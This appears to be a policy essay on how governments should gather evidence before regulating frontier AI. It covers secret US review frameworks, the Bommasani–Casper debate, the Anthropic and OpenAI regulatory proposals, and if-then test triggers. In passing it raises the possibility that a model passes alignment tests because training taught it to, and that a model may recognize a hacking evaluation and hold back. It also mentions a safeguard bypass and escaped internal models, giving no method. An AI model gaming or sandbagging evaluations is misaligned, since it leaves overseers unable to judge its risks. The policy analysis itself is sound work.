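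Companies don't know what they have to do, either. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, apparently not even the administration. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The Cato Institute (2026), which usually opposes regulation, complained that the public would not learn the criteria, which companies were covered, or the reasons for any verdict.

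Secrecy also makes unequal treatment hard to detect. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. He has no evidence that this has happened, but argues that nobody outside would find out if it did. He accepts that the June directive itself may have been legitimate.

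There were already grounds for suspicion. In February the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use Claude without limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center notes that a federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. The administration's allies deny that the dispute had anything to do with the directive. The government's limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later are some evidence for their view, since OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order after its own. That difference could reflect favoritism or just timing, and published criteria would help show which.

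Smaller companies have a simpler grievance. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. This may affect them little if the framework mostly exempts them, but a company that hasn't read it can hardly be sure. According to Nolan (2026), Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to conduct the reviews, where people can see and question them.

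Confidential review poses a problem for the argument that disclosure should guide regulation, mainly because it gives Congress no public record to work from. The executive branch may now know a good deal about what new models can do, but it can't pass a statute, and several senators had to write to the administration just to ask about the framework. Members of Congress can receive classified briefings, but they cannot quote them in a debate or give them to an outside expert to check. The government could collect excellent evidence for years and leave legislators not much better informed than they were in 2025.

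### Reporting to officials and to other developers

Noam Kolt, Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that developers report safety-critical information to government, others in the industry and civil society, as a middle course between secrecy and publication. Other developers could use the information to manage their own risks better, and policymakers could write more precise rules.

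The Fable 5 bypass shows how the arrangements differ:

| Who receives the evidence | What they would have learned in June | Who could have disputed it |
|---|---|---|
| The public, under SB 53 | Summaries of Anthropic's risk assessments at launch, and probably nothing about the bypass, since it came later and hurt nobody | Anyone, but only on what the summaries included |
| Federal officials only | The bypass, with access to the model | Anthropic, in private |
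| Officials and other developers | The bypass, in enough detail to try it on their own models | Rival developers, by showing whether their models did the same |

The disputed question was whether Fable 5 had revealed anything that other models could not. Rival developers could have answered it within days without making public how the bypass worked. They would not have been neutral, since each might have welcomed a competitor's product being offline. But any company that exaggerated the danger would have risked having the same standard applied to its own models.

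Parts of this already exist. The June order allows the government to share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and it sets up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate repairs to software flaws. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have started drafting a common scale for how serious a bypass is. It would score how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily someone could discover it. The first score for the Amazon finding would have been very low on Anthropic's account and high on the account in Fox Business, so officials using the scale would at least have known which fact to establish before they sent the letter.

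Sharing among developers would still do little for Congress or the public. The 2024 proposal helps somewhat by including civil society, because outside researchers could publicly object to a bad decision even if they had to keep the technical details confidential. A government could also publish its verdict and reasons at little risk once the developer has fixed the problem. Anthropic, for example, had blocked the Amazon technique by June 30.

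## How much evidence should come before binding rules

In June 2026 the US government restricted new AI models without stating what evidence would lead it to do so again. Researchers had been arguing since 2024 about how much evidence governments need before they impose binding rules on AI developers. By mid-2025 the main participants in that debate largely agreed that rules meant to produce evidence could come first. They still disagree about when stronger rules should follow, and disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 do not settle that question.

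### A call for evidence and a reply

In September 2024, while California's governor was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, 17 academics called for policy to follow the science. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, argued that "highly committal" policy should rest on evidence that meets a high standard. They feared that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They proposed four milestones:

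- a taxonomy of the ways AI could cause harm
- research on the marginal risk of each
- a taxonomy of possible policies
- a blueprint that matches conditions, such as a specific dangerous ability, to policy responses

The blueprint was the most promising idea, because people can agree on what to do if a dangerous ability appears even when they disagree about how likely that is.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that demanding too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. They distinguished substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient, for example, is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accepted that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive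 regulation, but thought it was a reason to adopt process regulation sooner.

They also think the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and there is no data on an unprecedented disaster until it happens, just as the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

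Industry money is another source of bias. Casper and colleagues pointed out that five of the 17 academics had ties to companies that their article did not disclose, including a senior position at Meta. The academics later added a note saying that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name the companies. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't refute their argument. The academics had also suggested transparency requirements and a registry of capable models, which AI companies might well have disliked.

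The complaint that the milestones were vague is more serious. Casper and colleagues noted that an existing database of AI risks had arguably met the first milestone before the academics proposed it. If nobody can tell when a milestone has been reached, opponents of regulation can always claim that it hasn't.

The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, since one side wanted strong evidence only for highly committal policy and the other wanted to start with rules that commit governments to little. Nine months after the original call, Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report, which recommended rules that generate evidence. In that report, Bommasani and colleagues counted theory, simulation and historical comparison as evidence. They argued that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode.

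### Fifteen ways to produce evidence

Casper and colleagues listed 15 objectives for a government that wants to learn about AI risks:

| Type | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Institutions | A government institute that studies risks, evaluates systems and recommends good practice |
| Documents from developers | Registration of frontier models; intended behavior and basic facts; internal risk assessments; outside risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security measures; use of computing power; shutdown procedures |
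| Scrutiny of those documents | Redacted versions for the public and full ones for regulators; power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers |
| Other duties | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

In February 2025, by their count, the European Union fully met nine of the objectives and partly met five. The United States met only the one for the institute. SB 53 has since added about six in California, on a generous reading, and parts of two more. It does not require registration or outside risk assessments, and it lets a developer keep the full version of a redacted document to itself.

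Most of the list consists of documents because companies have reasons not to write things down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw may later help an opposing lawyer. A company that follows such advice will have little to disclose, even if it is honest. They propose making documentation compulsory and letting courts compare it across companies, so that a developer with thin records looks worse than one that recorded its problems and dealt with them. California's use of OpenAI's own research in its lawsuit suggests that they were right about the incentive to avoid keeping records.

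They acknowledge that developers may find the duties burdensome, but reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this. They also expect that industry may fear the information will lead to stricter rules, and answer that if it does, it will be because legislators learned something that persuaded them.

That answer is reasonable but incomplete, because legislators could also learn something misleading. A list of 80 incidents looks alarming if it leaves out how many tests the company ran. The burden of "process" requirements also varies widely. Registering a model takes an afternoon, while a serious outside assessment could take weeks and require access to a company's most closely guarded systems.

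### What tobacco and climate change can teach

Casper and colleagues warn that calls for more evidence have often served to delay regulation. They print three unattributed quotations for readers to match to their sources: a doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter about SB 1047 from members of Congress. All three are requests for better evidence before the government acts, and they are hard to tell apart.

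A call for more evidence that resembles the tobacco industry's in 1965 is not necessarily dishonest, because an honest person facing real uncertainty would use much the same words. The tobacco industry's request was unreasonable because so much evidence already existed. According to the California report, a 1954 study had found a 52% higher death rate among smokers, and the US Surgeon General had formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. The tobacco companies' own research supported these findings. Similarly, ExxonMobil's researchers modeled future warming fairly accurately while the company publicly emphasized uncertainty.

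A better test for stalling is whether the people who want more evidence support measures that would produce it. Tobacco companies drowned out independent research, whereas the 17 academics asked for more of it. Governor Newsom also does reasonably well by this test, since he vetoed SB 1047 partly for lack of empirical evidence and then signed SB 53 a year later.

AI companies also differ from tobacco companies in what they say publicly. Several leading developers warn of catastrophe, and their critics often accuse them of exaggerating. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in the California report that they were not suggesting AI companies had the same motives as oil and tobacco companies. The comparison is a good reason to make AI companies disclose what they know, but it is not evidence that what they know is terrible.

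The examples are also selective. Casper and colleagues mention tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and in all four the warnings were right. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health restricted research that combined DNA from different organisms, after scientists warned of possible accidents. The feared accidents did not happen, and the agency relaxed most of the restrictions within a few years. That case shows that early alarm can be excessive, but also that a government can loosen a strict rule when reassuring evidence arrives.

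The most troubling lesson of the tobacco story for the argument about disclosure is that legislators can do very little even after excellent evidence becomes public. From 1966 the United States required cigarette packs to carry a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for this over stronger warnings, and weaker federal rules then overrode tougher state efforts. The states and the companies did not reach their big legal settlement until 1998, 34 years after the Surgeon General's report.

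The California report also includes success stories. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968. Federal safety officials estimate that seat belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades. Building codes improved through trial and error while people continued to build houses.

Both successes depended on frequent failures that society could survive. Thousands of car crashes a year provide good data on seat belts. Hacking by AI may come to resemble car crashes in this way, since attacks are common and most do limited damage. An engineered pandemic would not, because the harm would be enormous before there were enough cases to study. Bommasani and colleagues add that a government can regulate cars and buildings within its own borders, and that individuals cannot opt out of AI's effects on society.

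### Two dilemmas about timing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence dilemma as a choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting too long for better evidence. The 2025 edition, which the California report quotes, says that a sudden leap in AI capabilities could make some risks impossible to reduce.

The Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge, is that people can easily change a technology while it is new but do not yet know what it will do. By the time they know, it is so widely used that changing it is expensive. The California report uses the internet as an example. Its designers built it for a small group of users who trusted each other. In 1988 a student's program, meant only to count the machines online, spread out of his control and compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day. The design's weaknesses remained when the internet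 became commercial and are still costly.

Waiting brings better evidence but leaves fewer good options. The right balance depends heavily on whether a government can undo its mistakes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a rule would cost $2 billion a year and has a 50% chance of working. If it works, it prevents $5 billion of expected harm a year. Research will show within a year whether it works.

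If the legislature can repeal a useless rule, it should act now, because the expected gain in the first year is 0.5 × $5 billion − $2 billion = $0.5 billion. But if the rule would stay in force for ten years whatever the research showed, the legislature should wait, because it would face a 50% chance of wasting $2 billion a year for nine more years, an expected loss of $9 billion.

An expiry date can therefore strengthen the case for early action as much as better evidence would. The example also shows why process rules matter. If nobody has to do or publish the research, the legislature will know no more after waiting a year. And if society can't recover from the harm, no later correction will help, which favors acting early even when the evidence is weak.

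### Anthropic changes its mind

Anthropic's requests have changed over time, but they have not steadily become stricter. In March 2024, Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* called for effective outside testing of frontier models. That October, the company urged governments to act within 18 months, warning that the window for preventing risks was "closing fast". It wanted companies to publish safety policies and test results, with some way of verifying them, and regulators to encourage better practices. Anthropic recognized then that publication alone would not be enough, because a company could declare very weak safety practices.

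The July 2025 proposal kept the publication requirements but dropped the call for incentives to adopt better practices, and it did not require outside testing. The 18 months ended in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, declared the transparency stage over in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He wrote that "now the risks are clearly here" and called for binding regulation modeled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration. He gave two reasons for having put transparency first. The first was that nobody had known what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the important ones. Based on Anthropic's experience with its own safety framework, he thinks a fixed list of requirements could easily lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that hardly matter. The second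 reason was that measures such as transparency laws "felt like all that was possible" politically.

New evidence may not fully explain why Anthropic changed its policy proposal. If it had asked for disclosure partly because nothing stronger could pass, a change in the political mood could have led to the new proposal even without new evidence. Amodei does point to such a change, including a public backlash against leaving AI unregulated.

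Amodei's main evidence is Mythos Preview, which he says shows "beyond doubt" that AI models have become tools of strategic consequence. A shorter page with the same title, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, cites the thousands of serious software flaws that the model found. This is an odd choice, because outside testers confirmed that the model was much better at exploiting flaws but were much less sure that it was better at finding them. Amodei expects biological risks to follow soon, and risks from autonomous AI perhaps not long after. So he proposed rules for all these areas, with strong evidence of a new danger in cybersecurity and forecasts for the others.

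### What Anthropic would require

Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its Advanced AI Framework. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of SB 53's. The rules concern biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The main duties are:

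- Developers test their models for these four risks and publish the results. They also publish a report on their overall level of risk at least every six months.
- Within six months of the law's passage, each developer engages an independent evaluator, who sees the unredacted reports and the most capable models. The evaluator publishes a review stating any disagreement with the company's conclusions.
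- Developers protect their models from theft and regularly test their own defenses.
- They report serious incidents within 15 days. Unlike under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights would count even if nobody had been hurt.
- The government can block or deter the release of a dangerous model.

Anthropic says it is less sure about the last power and offers several versions of it. In one, an agency could act only if a developer had skipped a required step, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if an assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, stop further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, the law could make the agency go to court first, bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk, and require it to treat all developers alike.

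Two days after Anthropic published this, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend foreigners' access to its best models. Under the version just described, an agency probably could not have issued that order, because the warning came from another company and not from a required assessment. That would have protected Anthropic from a decision it considered unjustified, but it would also have prevented officials from issuing the order if the warning had been right.

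The proposal also leaves open the hardest judgment, which is how large a risk of catastrophe counts as "significant". An evaluator chosen by the developer would usually be the first to decide. Anthropic recognizes that companies may shop around for lenient evaluators, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random, at least when the stakes are high.

OpenAI had published a rival plan eight days earlier. According to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the plan would require government evaluation before release but would not let the evaluator block anything. If the evaluator missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The plan would also replace state laws with federal law. Khan warns that this could happen years before the federal tests were ready, leaving no working rules in the meantime. Anthropic wants states to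 keep their powers unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal, which would avoid most of that gap.

### Critics on several sides

Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, accuses Anthropic of using a "veneer of safety" to market itself. She also thinks the company has focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

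*The MisAnthropic Statement* made a broader attack on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public. It declared that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, reported that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures and that the share sale raised over $81 billion, the most ever. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which organized the statement.

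The signatories agree about Anthropic but little else. They include Nate Soares, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, and Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take part in a survey about extinction because of its premises. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) noted that they also include Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development. The statement contains no policy proposal, and it is hard to imagine one that all three would sign.

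The charge about weakened pledges has a clear basis, since Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February. The charge of self-serving regulation is harder to judge. Anthropic could easily pay for evaluators and audits, but a company just large enough to be covered would find it harder. Khan makes the same point about OpenAI's plan, comparing its requirements to a "tollbooth" for startups that reach the frontier. But the revenue and spending limits would exempt most small companies, and penalties would rise with global revenue. A rule can also be good even if it benefits the company that proposed it. Anthropic's interest is mainly a reason not to rely on its word about how dangerous its models are.

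Opponents of licensing think there is still too little evidence to justify it. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wrote in 2024 that governments should keep existing rules until they understand the marginal risks of AI. Someone with this view can accept that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at hacking and still ask how much additional damage such models have done. By November, most of the reported increase in AI-assisted attacks involved old flaws and cheap models.

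Licensing also works less well for open-weight models, because a government can order a company to stop serving a model from its own computers but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes an open letter from the summer of 2026 in support of such models. If they are only months behind the best closed ones, blocking a closed model's release delays access to similar capabilities by only months, unless the rules cover open models too.

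Supporters of a pause think the FAA is the wrong model for regulating AI. Aviation regulators learned much of what they know from crashes, and after a crash people can still improve the next airplane. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would not get a second attempt with a superhuman AI. A test that finds the danger only after someone has built the system might therefore come too late.

Amodei thinks that AI may come to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes, perhaps fairly soon, and that governments may then need tougher measures. His company called in June for an "option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. But he doesn't want governments to adopt the tougher measures yet, and he doesn't specify what evidence would show they were needed.

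### Evidence too opaque to support standards

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, thinks plans to verify companies' safety claims have started in the wrong place. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that their claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on a company's alignment tests because it is safe, or because training taught it to pass them.

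She therefore wants companies and investigators to produce much more evidence before anyone concentrates on auditing. She also wants them to publish that evidence along with their verdicts. Competitors could then copy methods that work, which is hard for them to arrange privately. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the debate, and readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She concedes that publication has limits, and her own team withheld its prompts and code from its report on the attack.

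Cotra thinks companies should slow down on their own when they need to, and that the world will eventually need enforceable standards for the whole industry, so she is not arguing for delay. But her argument is a serious problem for Anthropic's proposal, which would let an agency act when an evaluator finds a significant risk of losing control. If she is right, two competent evaluators could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions, and a court would have no accepted method for choosing between them. Khan raises the same problem with OpenAI's plan and extends it to self-improving AI, which also has no agreed measure.

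A legislature can treat the four risks differently. Hacking tests have become good enough for outsiders to compare models and repeat the results. Biological tests measure real abilities, but their connection to actual attacks is weak. For loss of control and automated research, the measurements themselves are in dispute. A legislature could reasonably attach binding consequences to hacking tests now, take precautions on biology because the possible harm is so large, and require developers to publish far more detailed evidence on the other two. The drawback is that the risk some experts fear most would get the weakest rules, possibly until it was too late to prevent the harm.

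### Agreeing on the trigger in advance

One way to make disclosure decisive is to state in advance which published results would bring which rules into force. The academics' 2024 blueprint was similar. Company safety frameworks already use the same "if-then" structure, and a law could too.

People who disagree about the future may find it easier to agree on what would trigger a rule than on an immediate rule. Suppose a rule would cost a developer $300 million, but only if a model passed a certain test. A skeptic who sees a 10% chance of that expects a cost of $30 million and might accept it to settle the argument. Someone who sees an 80% chance gets a rule they expect to apply. Once the test is done, both know who was right and have less reason to compromise. The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams made a joint forecast about scientific discovery but did not agree on what should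 happen if it failed, so nothing followed when it did.

A trigger for hacking might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The model attacks a simulated company network from start to finish, with its safeguards off | Real networks have defenders, so the test may exaggerate the danger |
| Result | It succeeds in at least five of ten attempts | Luck decides close cases |
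| Tester | A government institute, before general release | The model may recognize the test and hold back |
| Consequence | Organizations that maintain important software get access 60 days before everyone else | They may need longer to fix what they find |
| Expiry | The rule lapses after three years unless the legislature renews it | The legislature may let it lapse while the danger remains |

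The 2026 results show how such a rule could go wrong. In April, Mythos Preview completed the British institute's simulated attack in three of ten attempts, too few to trigger the rule, although Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release. A newer version, which Anthropic's partners already had in April, succeeded in six of ten and would have triggered it. The law would therefore have to require tests of the version the developer intends to release, and new tests whenever that version changes substantially.

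Ten attempts are also too few. A model that succeeds 60% of the time in the long run would get fewer than five successes in about 17% of ten-attempt tests. If a developer submitted three nearly identical versions, there would be about a 42% chance that at least one avoided the rule. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 50, a single version would avoid it less than 2% of the time. Hacking tests are cheap enough to repeat 100 times, but laboratory trials with human volunteers are not, so a similar trigger for biological weapons would have to allow for much more error.

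Better statistics would do less to fix other failures. If a bad result would hurt a company, it has a reason to avoid running the test, so the law would have to require the test. A rule about releases would not have covered the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack. Vague terms can also delay the whole system. Khan notes that in 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents count.

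The rules must also let someone change the trigger, and this may be the hardest part to design. Companies can rewrite their own triggers too easily. Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* reported that Anthropic had removed a "core safety commitment" from its policy in early 2026, and a few months later the company narrowed its threshold for novel weapons just before a model came close to it. A threshold fixed in a statute avoids that problem but can become outdated, since the best models may master a hacking test within months. A legislature could let an agency replace an outdated test if the agency publishes its reasons and applies the new test only to models that developers have not yet submitted.
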